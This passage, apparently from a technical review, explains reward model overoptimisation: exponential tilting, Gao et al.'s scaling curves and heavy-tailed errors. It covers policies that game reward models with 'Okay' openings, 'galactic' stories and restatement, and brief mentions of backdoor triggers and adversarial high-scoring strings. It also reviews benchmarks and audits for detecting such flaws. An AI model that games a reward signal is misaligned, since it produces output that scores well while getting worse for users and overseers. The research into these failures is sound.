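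where $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses. The policy can't change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It takes each response's starting probability, multiplies it by the exponential of the reward over the penalty weight, and rescales. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call this exponential tilting.

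Suppose again that a bad response has a starting probability of 0.001, and that its reward is 3 points higher than that of every other response. Its share under the best policy is

$$\frac{0.001\, e^{3/\beta}}{0.999 + 0.001\, e^{3/\beta}}$$

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Multiplier $e^{3/\beta}$ | Share of bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 22,026 | 96% |

The bad response makes up half of the output when $3/\beta = \log 999 \approx 6.9$, or $\beta \approx 0.43$. Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier $e^{3/\beta}$, so a modest reduction in $\beta$ can turn an occasional fault into the usual output.

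Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so the effect of a given penalty weight depends on the reward model's scale. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* uses $\beta = 0.005$ in its training runs. At that weight, a reward advantage of 0.035 would be enough to raise a 1-in-1,000 response to half of the output.

Real training may stop well short of the best policy, and it can only reinforce responses that the policy generates. Those runs sample 512 responses per step for 600 steps, so a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears about once every two steps. A response with a probability of 1 in a billion has about a 0.03% chance of appearing during the run, if its probability never changes.

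Training can change the probability of a response. Each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so training can reach a very unlikely response through a series of likelier ones. For example, a reply with one repeated sentence may lead to a reply with five. Best-of-n always samples from the same starting policy, so it can't build up an error this way.

### How quality changes with distance

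Stiennon and colleagues found that summaries improved and then got worse as optimisation increased, but human labels were too expensive to trace the curve in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

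The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the change in gold reward, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, with made-up values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4, or $n$ of about 150. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

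Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality held up under more optimization. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. The gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

A policy trained with the KL penalty had about the same gold reward as one trained without it at the same distance, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

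Ordinary random noise can't explain why true quality falls as reward rises. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. On average, half of any increase in reward is then real improvement and half is noise, so quality still rises with reward. For quality to fall, either the noise must produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does, or the errors must depend on what the policy writes. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, so the policy makes them much too long.

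This differs from overfitting because, as Lambert points out, the policy gets better at raising the reward, even on prompts held out from training.

The gold model is a convenient stand-in for people, but it is still a reward model. It shares an architecture with the smaller ones, so it may share some of their mistakes. If it does, the experiment understates the damage. The gold model also can't show errors caused by labellers choosing something other than what they wanted.

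### Later tests of the curve

The same rise and fall in quality has since appeared in different kinds of training. Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4 judging quality. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from written grading criteria. On medical questions, quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the reward kept rising to 72%.

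Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, rewarded a policy only for the number of words it wrote and measured quality with a 34-billion-parameter reward model. Quality rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell. The policy had started repeating itself, which is an easy way to write more words.

The researchers then multiplied the length reward by the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. Quality still fell eventually, but by much less. Also multiplying by a measure of relevance to the question prevented the steep drop. Singhal and colleagues had found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the benefit of a reward model, but Kim and Seo note that those runs lasted at most 400 steps, so they would have ended before the decline.

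Aouad and colleagues examined how much the amount of preference data matters. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they found the value of $n$, up to 8,192, that gave the highest quality. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

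They also derive an upper limit on the improvement in a simplified model, where the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the second term is about 8.7, so the limit stops rising once $K$ exceeds that value. The experiments support slow growth with data more firmly than they support this exact formula, since plain $\log M$ fitted nearly as well. They also involved selecting and reweighting sampled responses, not training a policy.

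An inaccurate reward doesn't always make quality rise and then fall as $n$ grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n never makes quality worse if the reward is too high by the same amount for every response. Quality can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover. It recovers in the example of the bad response that 1% of good ones outscore, because that response's share of the selected outputs shrinks again at large $n$.

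All of these experiments kept the reward fixed. In self-rewarding training, a model grades its own answers and learns from the grades, so a grading error can also make the grader worse. Zhu and colleagues corrupted some of the grades that Llama-3.1-8B gave itself on safety questions, until 72.1% of the grades agreed with GPT-5's. They compared normal self-rewarding training with a version that kept using the original grader. The first update was the same in both. Over the next two rounds, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points with self-grading and by 0.1 points with the fixed grader.

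### When a KL penalty fails to protect quality

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely to protect quality if extreme errors are common enough. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. The distribution of the error is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

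An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get an enormous average reward while staying as close as it likes to the starting policy. To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses with errors above $t$ to $c/t$. Those responses add roughly $c$ or more to the average reward, and the KL divergence is about

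$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X > t)}$$

With $c = 10$ and a power-law tail, $\Pr(X > t) = t^{-3}$, errors above the threshold $t$ average $1.5t$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the policy therefore gains about 15 points of reward with a divergence of 0.16. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it gains the same reward with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the tail instead shrinks exponentially, with $\Pr(X > t) = e^{-t}$, the same gain requires a divergence of nearly 15 at $t = 1{,}000$, and raising the threshold further doesn't reduce the divergence.

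At $t = 1{,}000$, 1% of this policy's responses have extremely high rewards and the other 99% are nearly unchanged. Average quality therefore hardly changes, provided quality is not heavy-tailed. The formula for the best policy also fails, because $Z$ is infinite however large the penalty weight $\beta$ is.

If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, the best policy's quality instead grows without limit as the penalty weight shrinks toward zero (assuming quality has no upper limit). But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that quality is normally distributed and that the reward model is accurate on very good and very bad responses but makes large errors on middling ones. Even if those errors are normally distributed and average zero, the highest rewards will go almost entirely to middling responses.

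Strictly speaking, no real reward model has heavy-tailed errors, because a limited context length allows only finitely many responses, so rewards have a maximum. The argument still applies if rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Bounding the reward prevents that pattern but has the drawbacks already described.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Results for random tokens were less clear with the larger model. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with a typical 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using the string in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by about 0.02 but require a KL divergence of 13.35, far more than best-of-1,000 sampling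 produces.

Heavy tails probably don't explain the usual cases of overoptimisation. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 had much higher rewards, but the heavy-tail argument depends on how often the starting policy would write such text, which is presumably almost never. But light-tailed, independent errors would not have produced the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the errors depend on quality, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models have heavy tails or that their own search missed some.

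### Training that filled replies with "Okay" and stories with "galactic"

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of this process. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter language model, on two tasks whose answers no program can check.

In the first task, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences from clinical psychologists. The researchers measured quality with MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In the second task, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward came from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on people's preferences between stories. A language model rated the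 stories on 22 criteria from the EQ-Bench Creative Writing benchmark, giving a score out of 100.

Each run lasted 200 steps, with 512 responses per step. The researchers compared training on the reward alone with training that also subtracted penalties.

| Task and training | Peak quality | Quality at step 200 | Average reward, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
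| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward alone, the reward kept rising while quality peaked and then fell. On 1,000 conversations held out from training, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. On held-out story prompts, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

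A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and so is a single story about a galactic empire. The reward model scored one response at a time, so its scores could not reflect that thousands of other responses shared the same feature. A small advantage in reward was then enough to make the feature common. The summaries that all contained "pls" and "negatively effecting" had a similar problem.

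The habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy wrote before each story, which the reward model never scored. The share of this reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum where the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

### Replies that restate the user's message

Many of the counselling replies also repeated what the patient had just said. In one conversation, a patient under stress says that all they can do is pray. The policy trained on the reward alone generates a reply that calls prayer a meaningful way to cope, lists the patient's worries, repeats that prayer is how they take care of themselves, and ends with a question about whether they want to talk about anything else. The policy trained with penalties generates a question on what the patient prays about when they think of their grandfather.

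Restating can also go wrong. When another patient mentions meeting his wife for ice cream after her dentist's appointment, the policy trained on the reward alone repeats this and then asks what she was like on "that first date".

These replies are only partly off-task, since most of them eventually ask a question. Counsellors also deliberately restate what people say to show that they have understood. Baldo and colleagues report a penalty for replies that spend three or more sentences restating before they ask anything. The reward model may favour something that tends to accompany restatement, such as length. Scoring the same reply with and without the restated part would settle this.

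### Penalties written during training

The penalties were not fixed in advance. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, read 32 recent responses with their rewards. It looked for faults in responses that had scored above the average for their prompt, since training was about to reinforce those. If it found the same fault in responses to at least two prompts, it could write a description of it as a new penalty. A smaller judge model then checked every response against the current list. The reward used for training was

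$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply to } y)$$

For example, a reply with a reward of 1.4 and three faults ends up at −0.1, below a faultless reply with a reward of 0.9. The system dropped a penalty from the list once no sampled response triggered it.

Over the run, this produced 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for writing. The counselling penalties include ones for asking several questions in one reply, explaining how a technique works without being asked, and using casual filler such as "Okay, so". In the writing run, a penalty from step 15 covers stray foreign characters and broken phrases mid-story. The policy had changed little by then, so the reward model may only have failed to penalise fragments that the policy already produced.

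The "Okay" opening is good evidence that the penalties themselves made the difference. Its share of replies grew in the same way in both counselling runs until a penalty covering it was added to the list in one of them. By the end, replies from the policy trained on the reward alone averaged more than four of the listed faults, while replies from the policy trained with penalties averaged fewer than two.

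Stopping training early would have achieved much of the same benefit as the penalties. The reward-only counselling policy scored 3.69 before it declined, compared with 3.80 at the end of training with penalties. For writing, the figures are 58.9 and 60.5. But a developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality to know when to stop. Quality also slipped from its peak in both runs with penalties.

About half of the counselling improvement comes from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic phrasing. Late in training, the policy trained with penalties averaged 3.66 on that criterion, and the policy trained without them averaged 2.52. On clinical accuracy, the averages were 3.73 with penalties and 3.54 without. It makes sense that the penalties helped most with natural phrasing, since they targeted formulaic phrasing, but this makes the overall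 score weaker evidence that the counselling itself got better.

The same model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients and rated the results. To check the ratings, Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations, and both rated the policy trained with penalties clearly higher. All three raters could still share preferences that patients and psychologists don't have. Outsiders can't repeat the counselling half of the work because the conversations are private and the reward model is proprietary, but the story prompts and their reward model are public.

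### Why retraining the reward model was not enough

The penalties revealed faults in the reward model, so the researchers tried to correct it directly. They built about 15,000 new pairs from responses written during training. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and received a high reward from the original model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added the new pairs to the original set of about 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, barely above the original model's 78.48%.

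Training a policy on the new reward model again made quality rise and then fall while the reward kept climbing. Baldo and colleagues say the faults in this run were mostly different. One new fault was extreme brevity, with replies such as "Night." that ended a conversation without acknowledging what the patient had said. Many of the original penalties were for long-winded replies, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to favour short ones too strongly. Some old faults came back, including long restatements and several questions in one reply.

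This may be partly because the researchers required each preferred response to score well with the original reward model. Any fault that raised the score but was missing from the list would therefore have been common among these responses, and the new pairs would have reinforced it.

They also retrained only once. Bukharin and colleagues needed two rounds before their attack stopped working, and policies trained on the repaired model then improved for longer. The formula from Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning suggests why repeated rounds help. If a developer retrains the reward model at $k$ equally spaced points, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same each time, the final quality rises by

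$$b\,d \log k$$

The formula assumes that each new reward model is as reliable near the current policy as the first one was near the starting policy. A single retrained model can't stay that reliable through a whole run, because the policy keeps moving away from the responses the model was retrained on.

Quality still rose and then fell in another experiment with longer conversations, and several of the same faults appeared. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored later replies with the earlier ones in its input, so it could in principle have penalised a fourth "Okay" in a row.

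## How the mismatch with human judgement is measured

Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is the most common measure of a reward model, but it only detects errors on the kinds of text in those pairs. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model, its accuracy on test pairs rose by only 0.13 points, and the policy trained on it still got worse. Other methods test the reward model on different text or examine its network, and they miss different errors.

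| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of preference pairs | Wrong rankings of ordinary answers | Kinds of text that the benchmark doesn't contain |
| Controlled edits | Rankings that depend on wording or layout | Errors that are the same before and after the edit |
| Scoring every one-token response | Every overrated response of that length to one prompt | Anything longer |
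| Search for high-scoring text | Weaknesses nobody had thought of | How often ordinary training would produce such text |
| Inspecting hidden states | Features that raise or lower the reward | Features that the chosen texts don't activate |
| Hand-built audit | How often a known fault outscores a good answer | Faults nobody thought to include |

### RewardBench 2

The original RewardBench pairs a better response with a worse one. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. A reward model passes a prompt if it gives the right answer the highest reward, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that other benchmarks had not used.

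The prompts fall into six domains. The last column gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | How the researchers checked it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then a person | 66.3 |
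| Math | 183 | Correct solution | Majority vote among answers, then a person | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as appropriate | Grading rubrics, then a person | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt as written | Spot checks of the method | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | A person | 81.2 |

For Focus, a language model slightly rewrote each prompt, and the answers to the rewritten prompts were used as the wrong answers, so they are fluent but off-task. A score of 98.4 means the reward model failed on about eight of the 495 prompts.

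Ties has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If the right answers get rewards from 4 to 7 and the best wrong one gets 2, the order is correct, but the gap of 2 is smaller than the spread of 3. Training would then push the policy toward the highest-scoring colour more strongly than away from wrong answers.

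The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 84.1, ahead of the judge model LMUnit at 82.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. It was still near the top a year later, when *Skill-RM* (2026) reported the same 84.1 for it and 82.3 for Auto-Rubric, a system that grades with written criteria. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* page, which has results for 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

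Models with similar average scores can differ widely in individual domains. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), the rubric-based judge scored 81.9 on precise instruction following and the Skywork model scored 64.1. On safety, the judge scored 72.4 and the Skywork model scored 96.7. The score in the domain closest to the intended use is therefore more useful to a developer than the average.

The model with the highest average scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers. Its benchmark results could not have revealed this because none of the six domains tests how models score loops or gibberish.

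### Style and contamination

RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests whether a reward model notices small changes in content and ignores style, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) explains. On its easy pairs, the correct response also has the more elaborate style. On normal pairs the styles match, and on hard pairs the wrong response has the more elaborate one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the accuracy of many reward models, including these:

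| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate in all three columns. The Gemma model's accuracy falls by 46.8 points from easy to hard, to below the 50% that guessing would give. For the last model, the difference is only 4.1 points, so newer training data has greatly reduced this error.

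Benchmark scores can also be too high because the test prompts were in the training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the developers of Skywork-Reward removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Most of that drop may be because the new test is harder. But scores on the two benchmarks also agreed less closely for other developers' models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the old benchmark.

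### Benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Benchmark accuracy predicts a reward model's usefulness for some uses but not others. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2. The quality of the choices had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

The 113 models covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Suppose a developer is choosing among models whose scores are only $u$ times as spread out. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, a correlation of $r$ shrinks to

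$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.87$ and $u = 0.25$, this is about 0.40. The benchmark can therefore separate good reward models from poor ones but provide little evidence about which of the top few is best.

The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Low-scoring reward models improved it less, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to about 60. Some reward models with even higher scores often failed to improve it. These had started from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning.

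For each reward model, the researchers reported the best version of the policy saved during training. A careful developer would choose a policy this way, but it hides overoptimisation, because a run that peaked at 60 and then collapsed looks the same as one that stayed at 60. Best-of-16 sampling also optimises only weakly against the reward model, since it can make a response at most 16 times as likely.

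Other comparisons also show that accuracy isn't enough to judge a reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised the reward mainly by making responses longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The researchers concluded that how easily a reward model could be exploited in this way mattered more than its RewardBench score.

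*R-Align* (2026) gives the clearest contrast, although it used judge models instead of reward models with a single output. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B performed about equally well as judges on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train Qwen3-8B under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the average quality of the other policy collapsed.

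These results make sense because a benchmark's responses are fixed and come mostly from language models not trained against the reward model under test. A more informative test would include responses from late in a training run, ideally one using the same policy and reward model.

### Edits that should not change the ranking

A developer can also test a reward model by changing text in ways that shouldn't matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the pairs in RewardBench and tested seven reward models and three judge models that ranked highly at the end of 2024. The table shows the percentage of pairs that three of the ten models ranked correctly before and after an edit.

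| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (a judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and responses | 91 → 92 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Paraphrase of the prompt and responses | 91 → 75 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped in maths solutions | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
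| "# bad" after each line of the right code, "# good" after the wrong | 93 → 22 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |
| The other response's code added at the end | 93 → 15 | 80 → 49 | 99 → 49 |

The swapped formats reveal a flaw in RewardBench. All its correct maths solutions put the final answer in a box, and all the wrong ones put it under an "# Answer" heading. A reward model could therefore rank these pairs correctly without checking the maths, and the falls of 14 to 22 points suggest that the models relied partly on the format.

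The added code never runs because it comes after the line where the program returns its result, so the edit doesn't change which program is correct. After this edit, the Skywork Llama model scored the wrong program higher 85% of the time, so its scores may depend largely on the code at the end of each response.

Irrelevant text can also raise accuracy. Adding phrases such as "and true is true" to the prompt and both responses raised the accuracy of another reward model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 71% to 83%. Of the 28 edits tested, 18 changed which of the seven reward models was most accurate.

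The paraphrases are less neutral than some of the other edits. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. If a paraphrase removed the subtle mistake that made a response worse, a change in the reward model's ranking would have been correct.

Wu and colleagues also trained a more consistent reward model. For each response $y$ with a human rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, they minimised

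$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x, \tilde{y})\big)^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The second term penalises any difference between the rewards for a response and its paraphrase. On the "chat hard" part of RewardBench, the average loss of accuracy from the edits fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. However, more than half of this improvement came from a lower starting point. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 66.4% on the original pairs and rose from 54.1% to 57.7% on the edited ones. The new model also coped better with kinds of edit it had never trained on.

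But a consistent reward model can still be wrong. It would pass this kind of test perfectly if it scored looping text above good answers both before and after every paraphrase.

### Scoring every one-token response

A very short response has so few possible forms that researchers can score them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as the response. The models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma about 256,000, including word fragments, pieces of code, emojis and blank space.

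The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, gave its highest reward to "LOVE" (4.56), followed by "felicity" (4.47) and "love" (4.34). Writing "love" in capitals therefore raised its reward by about 0.2 points. The model's lowest rewards, around −9.3, went to words such as "killers" and "massacres", but also to "pathologist" and to words for groups of people.

The rankings differed greatly between models, even between models from the same developer. Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models aren't interchangeable, even when they have similar training objectives and benchmark ranks. They also compared the scores with votes from a website where people choose which of two things they prefer. The reward models overvalued common words and gave low scores to mentions of some minority groups. Christian and colleagues think these low scores may come from training meant to prevent harmful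 output.

This method can't miss an overrated one-token response to the chosen prompt, but it is impractical for longer text. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16.4 billion two-token responses, which would take about 190 days to score at 1,000 per second. For longer responses, Christian and colleagues had to use a search, which can miss overrated ones.

The prompt also asks for one word, so a one-word answer is on-task. To test whether a reward model overrates near-empty responses, a developer could run the same scan on a prompt that needs a paragraph. Every single-token response should then score below a plain good answer, and the model has overrated any that doesn't.

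### Features behind unstable preferences

Sparse autoencoders, which the GPT-J researchers used to find the penalty on "I don't know", can also help explain why small edits change a ranking. In 2026, researchers applied them to reward models whose preferences reversed after edits that kept the meaning. The edits were paraphrases, inserted patterns and backdoor triggers (phrases that an attacker linked to a particular verdict during training).

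The original and altered texts activated clearly different features. The researchers attributed the reversals to features that help predict preferences on ordinary text but are easily disturbed. They tried two repairs that didn't require retraining the reward model. One suppressed the features that were unusually active, and the other learned a correction to them. Both substantially reduced wrong preferences on tests of harmlessness and hallucination and had little effect on ordinary inputs.

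This method can detect an error and locate its cause, but it requires access to the network's weights, whereas ARGO and searches for gibberish need only the rewards. The method also depends on the texts the researchers choose. To find the features that make a loop score well, they would need to include loops among the texts, because those features may differ from the ones that separate a paraphrase from its original.

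### Choosing a reference judgement

Researchers need a reference judgement of which response is better before they can call a reward wrong. Human ratings are the most direct reference, but they take time. Three people spending a minute each on every one of 4,000 pairs would work 200 hours in total. Bukharin and colleagues therefore had people compare only about 50 pairs for each reward model, and Gao and colleagues replaced people with a larger reward model.

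Raters also need checking. The usual way is to give several people the same pairs and calculate Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Labellers comparing Stiennon and colleagues' news summaries agreed 66.9% of the time. If each labeller chose the first summary half the time, $p_e = 0.5$ and $\kappa \approx 0.34$.

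Kappa can be misleading when nearly every pair has an obvious winner, as in a test of loops against good answers. Suppose two raters each choose the good answer 98% of the time and agree on 97% of pairs. By chance alone they would agree $0.98^2 + 0.02^2 \approx 96.1\%$ of the time, so kappa is only about 0.23. The raters are reliable, but their choices vary too little for kappa to reflect it. Researchers should also report the percentage of pairs on which raters agree, and mix in some ordinary pairs so that raters don't learn to expect an obvious winner.

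Using a stronger language model as the judge is much cheaper than paying people, but it may make the same mistakes as the reward model. Wu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B-Instruct both to write the paraphrases for their training data and to judge whether the resulting reward model chose better responses. Llama favoured the new reward model's choices over an ordinary reward model's in up to 59% of comparisons. The new reward model may have learned to penalise Llama's phrasing less, and Llama may rate text that resembles its own more highly. The result held among responses of nearly equal length, but the two models may still share other biases. A judge from another family of models, or a sample of human ratings, would be a better check.

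Requiring two models to agree, as RewardBench 2 does for factuality, helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each is independently wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong on 1% of the answers and both are right on 81%, so about 1.2% of the agreed labels are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, 10% of the agreed labels are wrong, the same as with one model. The rule also discards the answers on which the models disagree, which are probably the hardest.

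Which response is correct depends on whose preferences count. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can pick the response that suits a particular user. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was right on 67% to 72% of pairs, depending on the topic, and even Gemini-3-Flash never exceeded 76%.

These problems largely don't arise with degenerate and off-task text, because researchers who make a response bad on purpose already know the right ranking and need people only for a spot check.

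### Measures of repetition

Simple programs can detect some bad responses without a judge. One measure is the repeat score, the share of word sequences that are repeated. The looping maths answers scored close to 1, but some good text also scores well above zero.

The repeat score also counts repetition that is normal in a good response. A correct list of 50 sentences in the form "The capital of France is Paris" has 300 words and 299 neighbouring pairs of words. The pairs "The capital" and "capital of" recur in every sentence, so only 201 pairs are distinct, and the repeat score is $1 - 201/299 \approx 0.33$. In a song where a 30-word chorus appears three times among three different 30-word verses, about 31% of the three-word sequences are repeats. Code repeats variable names, brackets and standard phrases.

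Another measure of repetition is compressibility. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short reference to an earlier copy, so a looping response compresses to a tiny fraction of its original size. Unlike the repeat score, this measure doesn't require choosing a sequence length. It gives false alarms on the same lists, code and verse, as well as on tables. It is also useless for near-empty text, because the file format adds a few bytes and very short responses can grow when compressed.

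Comparing each response with a good answer to the same prompt removes many false alarms. If the prompt asks for 50 capitals, the good answer will also have a repeat score near 0.33, and only a response far above that needs a closer look. Checking the final few hundred words separately helps catch loops, which usually continue until the response ends.

Neither measure detects restated prompts, unfinished answers, or habits that appear only once per response, such as using the word "galactic" in almost every story. A developer can find such habits by counting how many responses to different prompts contain the same phrase and comparing that count with the starting policy's.

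### A worked audit

A developer can combine these ideas in a small audit of a reward model, using 1,000 prompts from the intended use that are not in the model's training data. For each prompt, the developer collects two good answers, one full and one brief, both in plain formatting, and has a person check them. The developer then builds four bad responses to each prompt. The examples here use the request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career.

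| Set | How to build it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Repeat one sentence of the full answer until the lengths match | "Talk to a mentor. Talk to a mentor. Talk to a mentor…" |
| Restated prompts | Rephrase the request several times without answering it | "You would like five ideas for enjoying your career again…" |
| Announced answers | Promise the content, then end the response | "Here are five ideas that will help:" |
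| Swapped prompts | Use a good answer of similar length to another prompt | Five tips for growing tomatoes |

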